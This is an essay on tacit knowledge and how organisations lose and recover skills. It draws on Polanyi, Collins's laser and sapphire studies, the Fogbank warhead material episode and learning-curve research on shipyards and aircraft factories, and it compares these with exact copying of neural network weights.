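# Exact copying of skill in AI models and the loss of expertise in human institutions

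## What is tacit skill, and how do people and neural networks pass it on?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not put, or cannot put, fully into words. They pass it on by working alongside one another, and it can disappear when they retire or stop practising, as American weapons engineers found when they tried to resume making a material called Fogbank. A trained neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, stores its skill as a long list of numbers, which a computer can copy exactly. How much does this difference matter, given that such networks usually need far more data than a person does to learn a skill?

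### Polanyi's account

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, begins with bodily skills. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but usually cannot explain how, and she may ride perfectly well with an entirely wrong theory of it. Polanyi argues that since she coordinates the muscular movements, she must in some sense know them, though only through the ride they add up to.

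He builds his definition of tacit knowledge on this. He calls it focal knowing when a person attends to a thing, and subsidiary knowing when she relies on her awareness of it while attending to something else. Her knowledge is tacit to the extent that she cannot tell which particulars she relies on. The two ways of knowing also interfere with each other. For example, a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses his stroke.

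Recognition works the same way. British police at the time kept a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but they treated the picture as only one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of his suspected accomplice, Gold, he hesitated, and he recognised Gold only after seeing a film of him walking. Medical students can read a list of a disease's symptoms in a textbook, but Polanyi thought the list was useless to them until they had learned to apply it at the bedside.

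According to Polanyi, teachers can teach a skill that they cannot fully put into words, but only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill in what the instruction leaves out. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi concedes that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill. But people could ride and swim before anyone made such studies, and practising the movements separately does not teach a learner how to combine them. On this account, "tacit" describes what a skilled person cannot put into words at a given time, and some of what is tacit today may become explicit later.

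In a passage that appears in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*, Polanyi holds that an apprentice who watches and imitates a master unconsciously picks up the rules of the art, including rules the master does not know. He concludes that a society that wants to keep such knowledge has to maintain a tradition of people learning from people.

### The TEA laser

Polanyi argued mostly from everyday cases and laboratory psychology, whereas the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he traced how British laboratories learned to build the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. Running a gas laser at higher pressure can give more power, but the electrical discharge that energises the gas then tends to collapse into an arc. The TEA design prevents this by sending the current across the laser's axis in pulses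 too short for an arc to build up. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in 1968 and announced it early in 1970.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. He interviewed their members, and later those of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The successful laboratories had learned through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff. Of the twelve transfers he mapped, four involved a person moving for a long period. Two respondents described failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser himself.

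One hidden cause was the length of an electrical lead. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how far apart they are. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that people working from the diagram naturally stood the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (the property by which a conductor resists rapid changes of current) was too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser had seen the metal framework that held the capacitor up close to the electrode, and built one too.

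The story of the lead is a recollection from half a century later, but the 1974 paper also shows that experts did not reliably know which features of their own device mattered. The success of one laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which physicists then thought insignificant. Conversely, one source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make them, but another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

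The laser case involves more than tacit skill, however, because some scientists withheld information on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always gave enough detail to prove the achievement but never enough for others to repeat it. Some of what was missing from the journals could therefore have been published. Collins also acknowledged that a laboratory might someday build the laser from publications alone, and he thought a new experimental field was unusually well suited to illustrating his thesis.

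### The sapphire measurement

Secrecy plays a smaller part in Collins's later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), which concerns a measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. A group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky made the measurement some twenty years before anyone in the West repeated it. The Q of a crystal is 2π times the energy stored in its vibration, divided by the energy lost in each cycle, so a crystal with a high Q rings for a long time. Builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted a high-Q material for their mirrors. The Moscow group reported values for sapphire of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature, but until the summer of 1999 no one elsewhere had got above about 5 × 10⁷.

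The procedure is simple to describe. The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it, and pumps the air out of the chamber. They then set the crystal ringing with an electric field and use a laser to watch the vibration die away. Nearly every fault lowers the result, because it lets energy leak into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air.

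In 1998 physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They measured no high Q on either visit. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks trying 20 different suspensions with a crystal Checkhov had left behind, before he told them that he had misremembered and the crystal was a poor one. They kept going because they had come to trust him by watching him work. Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after another week the group measured a Q above 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

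Their leader said they had learned patience. Checkhov would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed a figure. He also halved the two-and-a-half-hour pumping time by accepting a worse vacuum in exploratory runs, used a much shorter suspension, and replaced steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk. The thread needed a trace of grease, so he applied lard or ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

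The twenty-year figure is the gap between the first Russian measurements and their repetition, and Collins describes only "some years" of Western effort within that period. He attributes part of the delay to tacit knowledge. Western physicists also suspected that the Russians had special crystals, and had few ties through which to judge them. An Australian group briefly reported an independent replication with tungsten wire in July 1999, so personal contact with Moscow may not have been the only way to repeat the measurements.

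### Five kinds of tacit knowledge

In this paper, Collins defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He distinguishes five kinds.

1. Concealed knowledge: the expert does not want to reveal the tricks of the trade, or a journal has no room for them. The TEA laser builders who answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing are an example.
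2. Mismatched salience: expert and learner attend to different variables, so that the expert does not realise what needs saying and the learner does not know what to ask. The Glasgow group had no reason to ask whether a shorter thread would save them work.
3. Ostensive knowledge: pointing, demonstrating or feeling conveys what words and pictures do not. An experimenter judged by eye whether the band of grease on the crystal was thick enough, and no vocabulary exists for the right amount.
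4. Unrecognised knowledge: the expert does something that matters without realising that it matters, and the learner copies the habit. Collins (2000), in the working-paper version of the sapphire study, gives the varnish that Stradivarius used on his violins and passed on to his apprentices.
5. Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge: people do things, such as forming acceptable phrases in their native language, without knowing how they do them. Philosophers disagree about whether science will one day explain all such abilities. Collins thinks that none of this kind passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the broad language of science.

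The boundaries are loose, and Collins himself places the greasing of the thread under three headings. A coarser division is more useful for explaining how skills get lost. Some knowledge is merely unsaid, such as the pressure used in trial runs, which would fit in one line of a published report. An organisation that fears losing such knowledge can ask its experts and write down the answers.

This remedy is hard to apply to unrecognised knowledge, because nobody knows that it should be recorded. Such knowledge can survive for generations as habit and then vanish when the habit stops. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) makes the same distinction and mentions a journal that has scientists film their techniques. A film may well capture a movement that the scientist would never have thought to mention. The editorial's own example is weaker, though. It includes the greased thread among the things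 that neither teacher nor pupil knew to be important, but the Moscow group had already stated in a book that a fatty film mattered, and had even named pork fat. The book could not convey how much fat to use.

Bodily skill presents another difficulty because each learner has to train their own muscles and reflexes. The historian of science Steven Shapin observes in *An Example of the Good Life* that nobody can write instructions that would let a non-cyclist read them, get on a bicycle and ride off. Even a complete and correct theory of balance would not make this possible. Some laboratory work also depends on physical traits rather than knowledge. The Glasgow physicists found that only certain people's skin produced the right grease.

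### Weights, checkpoints and copies

One way to make a difficult procedure routine, Collins adds, is to package it in a "turnkey" apparatus that works without the original experts. A trained neural network somewhat resembles such an apparatus, except that no engineer designed the part that carries out the procedure.

A neural network is a very long arithmetical formula. It takes an input, such as a stretch of text, in the form of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many successive layers with simple non-linear steps in between, and produces an output. The weights are the numbers inside the formula that determine how it responds, and there may be many billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs the network on an example, compares the output with the desired one, and expresses the discrepancy as a single number, the loss *L*. It then works out, for every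 weight *w*, in which direction a small change would reduce the loss, and makes that change:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples. A language model's basic task is to predict the next word or word fragment, and developers then train the model further on data such as sample answers and ratings. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and people can rarely say what a particular weight contributes. Finding out whether the weights hold the kind of skill that Polanyi described requires experiments.

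Developers periodically save a model's weights to a file called a checkpoint. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 200 gigabytes. A computer copies this file bit by bit, the same way it copies a photograph or any other file, and comparing checksums (short codes computed from the contents) will expose almost any error. The laboratory that passed on the electrode design had to judge which features mattered, and it judged badly. An engineer can copy a checkpoint without knowing which weights matter, because the copy includes all of them, useful or not, along with any faults left over from training.

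An apprentice gets nothing of this sort and has to rebuild the skill in his own nervous system from what he sees and hears the master do. Polanyi described this as a gap that the pupil must bridge for himself. The nearest thing to apprenticeship among neural networks is distillation, in which developers train one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For each chosen input, training reduces the difference between the student's output and the teacher's. The student ends up with its own weights, often fewer than the teacher has. It acquires the teacher's skill only to the extent that the chosen inputs bring out that skill and the student has the capacity to reproduce it, so distillation, like teaching, loses some of the skill.

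Fine-tuning differs from both because developers continue training an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. This changes the weights, so the result is no longer an exact copy of the original, although the earlier checkpoint remains available if somebody has kept it.

Copying does not make a skill easier to acquire the first time. Sample efficiency measures how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If one learner reaches a certain score after 100 examples and another needs 10,000, the first is a hundred times more sample-efficient at that task and that level. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as practice. The Glasgow physicists spent only about three weeks with their Russian colleagues, but they already had years of laboratory training. Even so, people are far more sample-efficient than current neural networks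 at many skills. But a network's developers can train it once and then run as many copies as their hardware allows, or store the file for later use, whereas every new apprentice has to repeat the practice.

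## What was lost, and recovered, in the Fogbank episode?

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on its Trident submarine missiles. Its composition and manufacture are secret, but official documents describe how the government stopped making it and what happened when it tried to start again in the 2000s. The physicists who struggled with lasers and sapphire could visit someone who had succeeded, but the Fogbank engineers had few such people to consult.

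### From production to recovery

Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank from 1975 until 1989, when production of the W76 ended, according to Jonathan Last's article *The Fog of War* in the Washington Examiner. The building then stood idle, and in the early 1990s officials decided to give up production and dismantle the facility. They left only a small pilot plant with a few machines for making test quantities.

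The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992, and in 1996 it began a programme to refurbish its existing warheads instead of designing new ones. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the warheads, settled on a plan for the W76 that required new Fogbank.

The fullest public account of what followed is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. NNSA recognised from the start that Fogbank was one of the programme's highest risks. The weapons complex had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how to run it had retired or left. NNSA therefore planned to build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process. Meanwhile, its staff would practise in the pilot plant,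 and NNSA would develop an alternative material that was easier to make.

The practice runs lasted from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. It paid for more work in 2004, and staff then discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, but they did less of this work than NNSA had intended. NNSA gave up the alternative material almost immediately, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. The Navy also preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and computer simulations could not yet show that a substitute would perform identically. NNSA warned in its own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

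NNSA meant to open the new plant in March 2005, but it started up about a year late. The contractor had underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and to calibrate the instruments. The contractor and NNSA also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and late in the project NNSA insisted on stricter ones, which meant installing weather- and earthquake-proof equipment. The manager of the W76 programme could not settle the dispute because the people building the plant answered to a different office.

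In March 2007 NNSA found that the final batches of Fogbank had problems. It still hoped to complete the first refurbished W76 that September, so it launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and production plants. The effort failed, and NNSA postponed the date by a year and returned to the alternative material it had set aside in 2000. The new plant began producing usable Fogbank in the spring of 2008, and NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead that September.

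Deliveries to the Navy then slipped again, and newspapers blamed Fogbank for this too. NNSA had announced in February 2009 that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished warhead. Physics Today's *Refurbishing US nuclear warheads is now behind schedule* (2009), summarising a Los Angeles Times story, reported that no warhead had been delivered. That story, Ralph Vartabedian's *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, put the first batch about two years behind schedule. But *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, by the weapons expert Jeffrey Lewis (2009), traced the new delay to a different component. Lewis agreed that NNSA had managed Fogbank production badly, but by then it had solved the manufacturing problem. Fogbank accounts only for the one-year delay from September 2007 to September 2008.

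### The cost

GAO put the overrun at $69 million. Of this, NNSA spent $22 million on solving the production problems and $23 million on developing the alternative material. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby during the 2008 fiscal year. Some accounts give a total of $92 million, but this counts the $23 million for the alternative material twice. Last's article, for example, says NNSA invested $23 million in the alternative and then spent an "additional" $69 million.

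Less than a third of the overrun was therefore spent on getting Fogbank itself to work. But none of the three items covers the new plant or the practice runs that NNSA had planned from the outset. The $69 million covers only the unplanned costs, so the full cost of regaining the skill must have been higher. It was still small compared with the cost of the whole programme, which NNSA estimated between 2004 and 2006 at anywhere from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion.

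Part of the standby money at Pantex went to maintaining technicians' skills during a one-year gap when they had no refurbished warheads to assemble. Nobody seems to have made a similar arrangement for the Fogbank workers after 1989.

### Forgetting or mismanagement?

GAO states that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material", but it puts at least as much weight on poor management. It also notes that the plant started late by almost exactly as long as the programme was delayed.

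The dates suggest that NNSA needed two years of trial production because knowledge had been lost, and that it missed its deadline because the plant opened late. The plant started up in about the spring of 2006 and produced usable Fogbank from the spring of 2008, so relearning the process took roughly the two years NNSA had allowed. If the plant had opened on time and the work had gone at the same pace, the engineers would have had good material by about the spring of 2007, some months before they needed it. This estimate is rough, because the dates are approximate and the emergency effort may have sped up the later work.

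Commentators at the time tended to choose one explanation. Vartabedian wrote that the delay appeared to confirm long-standing fears that expertise was being lost as Cold War scientists retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) quotes this passage and objects that GAO had described a badly run programme, not a lack of technical expertise. The Arms Control Association likewise blamed an unrealistic timetable, the quarrel over safety and weak oversight.

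Good evidence from before and after the failed batches supports the management reading. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *W76 Life Extension Project* (2006) had warned ten months earlier that NNSA was postponing tests and cutting back the work meant to support its production decisions. GAO later closed two of its most relevant recommendations as "not implemented". One was to set realistic schedules, and GAO found unrealistic schedules in four later warhead programmes. The other was for the managers of new plants to coordinate with the managers of the warheads that would depend on those plants.

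Still, forgetting and mismanagement are hard to separate here. The Fogbank plant was Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and GAO thought that the lack of recent experience with construction projects and safety rules had made trouble more likely. Y-12 was out of practice at building plants as well as at making Fogbank, and this probably contributed to the late opening. Managers had also decided how many records to keep and what to dismantle. A single case cannot show how quickly organisations usually forget, which researchers have measured in factories, but this one does show that they can forget through bad planning.

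In August 2009 NNSA issued a list of questions and answers, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces in full. The agency wrote that it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it". It said that it had closed the old facility and had to create a new one from scratch, and that any complex new process brings difficulties. But in the same answer it conceded that many of the experienced people had retired and that their absence made the task harder. A few months earlier, according to Last, NNSA had been describing the episode as an example of "lost knowledge".

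Each of these parties had something at stake. NNSA wanted to reassure Congress and the Navy. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* notes that advocates of an entirely new warhead had cited Fogbank as a reason to stop refurbishing old ones. Opponents of new warheads preferred to think that competent management would have been enough. Nuclear Watch, which favours disarmament, oversimplifies when it concludes that NNSA only had to give the work some emphasis. Code Blue gave Fogbank a great deal of emphasis in 2007 and still missed its deadline, and the engineers succeeded only after they discovered something about the process that nobody had known.

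### The impurity

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that most of the people who originally produced Fogbank were no longer available, so engineers reconstructed the process from historical records. They ran it in a plant that met modern health and safety requirements. The new Fogbank was unusable because it was purer than the old material. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is responsible for the W76's nuclear design, described this discovery in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*.

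The old purification had left behind some of an impurity that a later stage of manufacture depended on. Nobody had documented or tested for this dependence, or controlled how much of the impurity remained. The new purification removed more of it. The engineers then had production failures like those the original scientists had noted, and connected them with the reduced impurity only after a formal investigation of causes. They worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added that amount in a separate step and monitored it. NNSA certified the revised process in 2008.

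The public has only an outline of the episode, from an official publication about a secret material, and outsiders cannot check it. If the outline is right, the first makers never fully understood their own process. They had seen similar failures but still made good Fogbank, apparently because their purification happened to leave enough of the impurity in place. Their successors recovered the ability to make Fogbank and also learned what the first makers had not known, that the impurity mattered and how much of it to add.

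The finding also helps explain why NNSA denied that the recipe had been lost. Engineers had enough of it to reconstruct the process, but they went wrong at a step they had improved. Even if nobody lost the recipe, it was not enough to make Fogbank, because it had never included the one condition that caused the trouble. GAO is surely right that the departures did harm, since staff in the pilot plant had to rediscover which techniques affected quality. But if the people who retired never knew about the impurity, their departure does not explain why later staff didn't know about it.

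The Fogbank workers may not have been doing anything special. They ran the purification equipment they had, and the impurity stayed in the material. Their case is closer to the metal framework of the TEA laser than to the habits that Collins calls unrecognised knowledge. The framework worked for visitors who copied it whether or not they knew why, and anyone who had faithfully rebuilt the old Fogbank plant would likewise have got the impurity.

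### What would have prevented the loss?

Better records would have spared the engineers some of the relearning, especially where the old staff knew what they were doing but had not written it down. They would have helped with the impurity only if somebody had recorded details that seemed irrelevant at the time. For example, a complete analysis of samples from every stage would have let the engineers compare the new material with the old and notice what was missing. Recording details without knowing which will matter is expensive, and nobody can record everything.

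Keeping the experienced staff would have helped in other ways, since they knew the techniques and might have recognised the failures when these reappeared. But in a new plant with a new purification process, they too would have made material that was too pure, and they had no ready explanation for the problem. Keeping production going, even on a small scale, would have helped more. If only the purification had then changed, the engineers would have had an obvious cause to check when quality fell. In 2006 nearly everything had changed at once, including the staff, the building and the safety rules.

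Suppose instead that somebody could have copied the workers' skill exactly in 1989 and restored it in 2006, as an engineer restores a checkpoint. The quality of a batch, *q*, depends on the skill of the people who make it, *s*, and on the conditions in which they work, *c*, which include the equipment and the raw materials:

*q* = *F*(*s*, *c*)

An exact copy guarantees the same *s*, but it guarantees the same *q* only if *c* is also the same or the differences in *c* do not matter. Skilled people can often make up for a change in conditions, as the Moscow physicist did in Glasgow, but they must be able to detect the change or its effects, and know or find out what to do about it. Nobody was monitoring the impurity, which was part of *c*. The restored workers would have done everything just as they did in 1989, and the new plant would still have produced bad Fogbank until somebody investigated.

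The same limit would apply to a neural network. Suppose developers had trained one on the old plant's instrument readings so that it could run the process, and had saved its weights. If the impurity level had varied from batch to batch and some instrument had responded to it, the network might have learned to link that reading with good quality, even though no worker knew of the connection. If the level had stayed nearly constant, or no instrument had detected it, the network could not have learned the link from its training data, and a perfect copy of the weights would have reproduced the skill with the same gap.

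An exact copy of the 1989 operators' skill would still have been useful. It would have saved the time that staff spent rediscovering techniques, and it would have made the failure easier to diagnose, because engineers could have ruled out the operators as the cause and looked at the plant. Without it, they could not easily tell whether a bad batch came from the operators' inexperience or from the process.

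Only a copy of the plant and its inputs would have preserved the impurity without anyone needing to know about it. Mothballing the old facility would have come closest, though modern safety rules might not have allowed NNSA to reopen it unchanged. It would also have been expensive. Standby at Pantex cost $24 million for one year, and at that rate the eleven years from 1989 to 2000 would have cost $264 million, almost four times the Fogbank overrun. A single production line would presumably have cost much less than a whole assembly plant, so the comparison proves little about Fogbank. It does suggest that letting a skill lapse and relearning it can be cheaper than keeping people and machinery idle, whereas storing a model's weights costs very little.

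An existing stock of a material can sometimes replace both the skill and the plant needed to make it. In the same report, GAO describes the refurbishment of the B61 bomb, which required a plastic that NNSA no longer made. NNSA tried to develop a substitute, which added $11 million to the cost, but could not make one that met the requirements. The military then relaxed the requirements enough for NNSA to use the original plastic, which it recovered from bombs it was taking apart. This worked only because the military had cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds and had old ones to spare.

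In the context of chip design, *Academia x Industry* (2026) argues that in a workflow built around AI, expertise that nobody has encoded for the AI system stays lost, however much the model improves. In ordinary engineering teams, colleagues pick up at least fragments of it through mentoring and debugging. Fogbank partly supports this argument, since even with perfect memories the old workers could not have supplied a fact they never knew. But the engineers found that fact by investigating the failed material. People or machines that can run experiments can recover knowledge that nobody ever recorded, though it may take them a year and many failed batches.

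An exact copy of the old plant would probably have produced good Fogbank sooner, but its operators still wouldn't have known why it was good, and the next change of equipment or supplier could have disrupted the process. The engineers who recovered the process in 2008 could record how much of the impurity Fogbank needed, so anyone who has to restart production again should at least have that information.

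## How fast do organisations lose skills they have stopped using?

Nobody measured how quickly the Fogbank workers' skill faded after 1989. Shipyards and aircraft factories give a better idea of the rate, because they build the same product many times and record the labour used. If a factory needs more labour per aircraft after a slack period than before it, forgetting may be the reason.

### Measuring forgetting

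The measurement begins with the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright observed that the labour needed for each airframe fell by about 20% every time a factory doubled the total number it had built. Economists usually write this as

*L* = *A* · *K*ᵝ

where *L* is the labour for the next unit, *A* is a constant, *K* is the producer's experience and *β* is a negative number. Wright's 20% corresponds to a *β* of about −0.32.

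In the original version, *K* is simply the number of units made so far, so a ship launched three years ago counts for as much as one launched last month. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, let old experience fade:

*K*(*t*) = *λK*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t* − 1)

Here *q* is the number of units produced in a month, and *λ* is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If *λ* is 1, no experience is lost. If production stops, the share left after a year is *λ*¹², which is about 61% for a *λ* of 0.96 and about 3% for 0.75. Experience halves in 17 months at 0.96 and in less than two and a half months at 0.75.

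The effect on cost is smaller than these percentages suggest. On Wright's curve, a year without production would raise the labour needed for the next unit by about 17% if *λ* is 0.96, and would triple it if *λ* is 0.75.

In this model, a factory loses experience even while it is working. If it makes *q* units every month, its experience levels off at *q*/(1 − *λ*), where it loses as much each month as it gains. That level equals 25 months of output when *λ* is 0.96 and four months when *λ* is 0.75. A slow production line therefore never becomes as efficient as a fast one. A saved checkpoint of a neural network, by contrast, has a *λ* of 1 for as long as somebody keeps the file intact.

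Economists can't easily estimate *λ* when output is steady. Benkard notes in *Learning and Forgetting* that the same production figures might fit either a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% learning rate with 5% forgetting. To tell the two apart, economists need data from a producer whose output rises and falls.

### Liberty ships

American yards mass-produced Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry* (Bongers, 2017) reports in its review of the research that 16 yards built 2,580 of them. The labour needed for each ship fell by more than half between December 1941 and December 1944.

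Argote and colleagues used data from 13 of these yards to estimate a monthly *λ* of 0.75, which means that only 3.2% of a yard's knowledge at the start of a year would remain at the end. They calculated the yearly figure by compounding the monthly rate, not by observing yards that stood idle for a year. They concluded that cumulative output, the usual measure of experience, greatly overstates how long learning lasts.

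Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the same case using data from primary sources in the National Archives. He controlled for changes in the mix of ships the yards were building and tried other forms of the learning curve. He estimated much lower rates of forgetting than earlier work had, and concluded that the true rate might well be zero.

A blog post, *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate knowledge. Hidalgo gives the monthly loss of knowledge as 15% to 25% in the 1990 estimate and 3% to 6% in Thompson's, and says that a yard at Thompson's rate would lose half its knowledge in about a year. This is roughly right at 6%, but at 3% a yard would still have 69% of its knowledge after a year. Hidalgo's summary also leaves out Thompson's conclusion that there may have been no forgetting.

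Studies of the same ships can disagree so much partly because of product mix. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar vessel needs extra labour for a while, and an economist who counts all vessels alike may mistake this for forgetting. Equipment and quality matter too. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, had already found that estimates of learning changed once he included better data on the yards' capital investment, and that some of the productivity gain came from a drop in quality. Because economists estimate *β* and *λ* together, a mistake about how much the yards learned can also distort the estimate of how much they forgot.

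### The Lockheed L-1011

Benkard's 2000 study examines production of the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed built 250 TriStars between 1970 and 1984, at rates of between 4 and 42 a year, and gave Benkard the direct labour hours for all but the last twelve. The hours per aircraft fell along an ordinary learning curve until number 112, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. They then rose to a second peak in March 1980, with number 181.

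A learning curve without forgetting fits the first 112 aircraft well, but over the whole run it leaves about 45% of the variation in labour unexplained. When Benkard added forgetting to the model, the unexplained share fell to about 9%, and he estimated *λ* at 0.952.

Benkard then allowed for Lockheed's introduction in 1978 of the L-1011-500, a version with a shorter fuselage. He estimated that about 70% of workers' experience with the older models carried over to it, so the first -500 took roughly 25% more labour than another aircraft of the old type would have. With this adjustment *λ* rose to 0.960, because some of the apparent forgetting was unfamiliarity with the new model.

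Benkard explains the remaining loss mainly by layoffs and turnover. Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell and often could not rehire them when orders recovered. The union contract also gave senior employees "bumping rights", which let someone whose job disappeared displace a junior colleague, who might then displace another. When employment grew again, the company had to fill vacancies from within where it could, and in the industry a single opening could affect as many as ten positions. A riveter who moved to a different assembly might remember everything about her old job and still have to learn the new one. Benkard points out that an organisation can lose skills this way even if no employee has forgotten anything.

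### What else looks like forgetting?

Benkard tested several other explanations for the rise in hours. One was a strike at the end of 1977, but Lockheed was building few aircraft then, and including the strike in the model made little difference. Another was that Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll. Hours per aircraft should then have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high.

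Another explanation, which is harder to dismiss, is that making two models at once is inefficient. A learning curve with no forgetting, but with a fixed penalty for every aircraft built after the -500 arrived, fits the data almost as closely as Benkard's preferred model. He rejects it because it does not account for the early rise in hours, or for why the -500 took more and more labour for about two years after its introduction, when Lockheed was still making the same models and building them faster.

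*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a later study by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, in which forgetting played a much smaller role in the L-1011's costs than Benkard had found. Two of the three had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. They knew that parts can run short, and that airlines with grounded aircraft may ask the manufacturer to take spares from unfinished ones. The study's model included parts shortages, strikes and grounded aircraft, and it tracked the MD-80's costs closely without organisational forgetting. For the L-1011, though, the researchers had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages and had to use a substitute measure.

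The same economists found that costs at both companies rose slightly just before and after strikes, then soon returned to normal. This is good evidence about the effect of workers' short absences from the line, but poor evidence about layoffs, because the same people return after a strike and their supervisors have usually kept working throughout.

Individuals lose some skill when they stop practising. In a laboratory experiment reported in Charles Bailey's *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and dismantle a mechanical apparatus, then came back up to 114 days later. The amount they had learned and the length of the break jointly explained 71% of the variation in how much they forgot, and those who had learned more had more to lose.

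Together, these studies suggest that a loss of 25% a month is far too high for a factory that keeps most of its staff. Benkard's estimate of 4% or 5% is more plausible, but it comes from a company with unusually disruptive employment rules, and parts shortages may account for some of the measured loss.

### A rocket engine, a reactor and a submarine

Most of the factories in these studies slowed down but did not close. In three well-known cases, engineers returned to a kind of work their organisation had not done for years.

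The Saturn V rocket, which took astronauts to the Moon, had five F-1 engines in its first stage and last flew in 1973. NASA kept the drawings on microfilm, despite a popular story that it lost them. Rocketdyne, which made the F-1, had also collected notes on how to build it in case production resumed. In 2012 and 2013, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center dismantled a stored F-1, scanned the parts and test-fired the gas generator, which drives the engine's pumps. Lee Hutchinson reported in Ars Technica (2013) that the original builders had welded and adjusted each engine by hand, and that the drawings did not include all of their changes.

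Scanning a part can reveal its final shape, including changes that nobody wrote down, but not how the welder achieved it. NASA never put the F-1 back into production, so nobody knows how much time and money it would have taken to recover the skill fully. The engineers who proposed a new version, the F-1B, planned to simplify the engine and use modern manufacturing methods rather than relearn all the old handwork. Even with the old skills, rebuilding the original would have been difficult because many of its components and suppliers no longer existed.

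Flamanville 3, a nuclear reactor in Normandy, was built by an industry that had kept operating reactors but stopped building them. When the French utility EDF began construction in 2007, it had the records and staff to run its 58 existing reactors, but France had not started building a new one since 1991. When Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of Peugeot Citroën, reviewed the project in 2019 at the request of EDF's chairman, its estimated cost had risen from €3.3 billion to €12.4 billion, and EDF expected it to open about ten years late.

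Folz found a widespread loss of skills, notably in welding, at both EDF and its suppliers. He also blamed an unrealistic budget and timetable, an unfinished design and weak project management. These causes are hard to separate, as the faulty welds in the main steam pipes show. EDF raised its cost estimate by €1.5 billion when it set out how it would repair them. The problem arose partly because the subcontractor had never received the special quality requirements, which even excellent welders might have failed to meet without knowing about them. China, which had been building reactors steadily, finished two of the same design before Flamanville, despite starting them later. Practice probably helped, although the Chinese projects also differed in regulation, labour and management.

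Britain's Astute submarine programme suffered a similar loss of skill. The yard at Barrow-in-Furness had built nuclear submarines for decades, and the older designs survived. But the yard shed thousands of workers as it finished building the previous class, the Vanguard, and it did not start building the first Astute until 2001. In a 2011 study for the research organisation RAND, John Schank and colleagues describe a loss of experienced designers and builders at the yard, and of experts at the Ministry of Defence who could oversee them.

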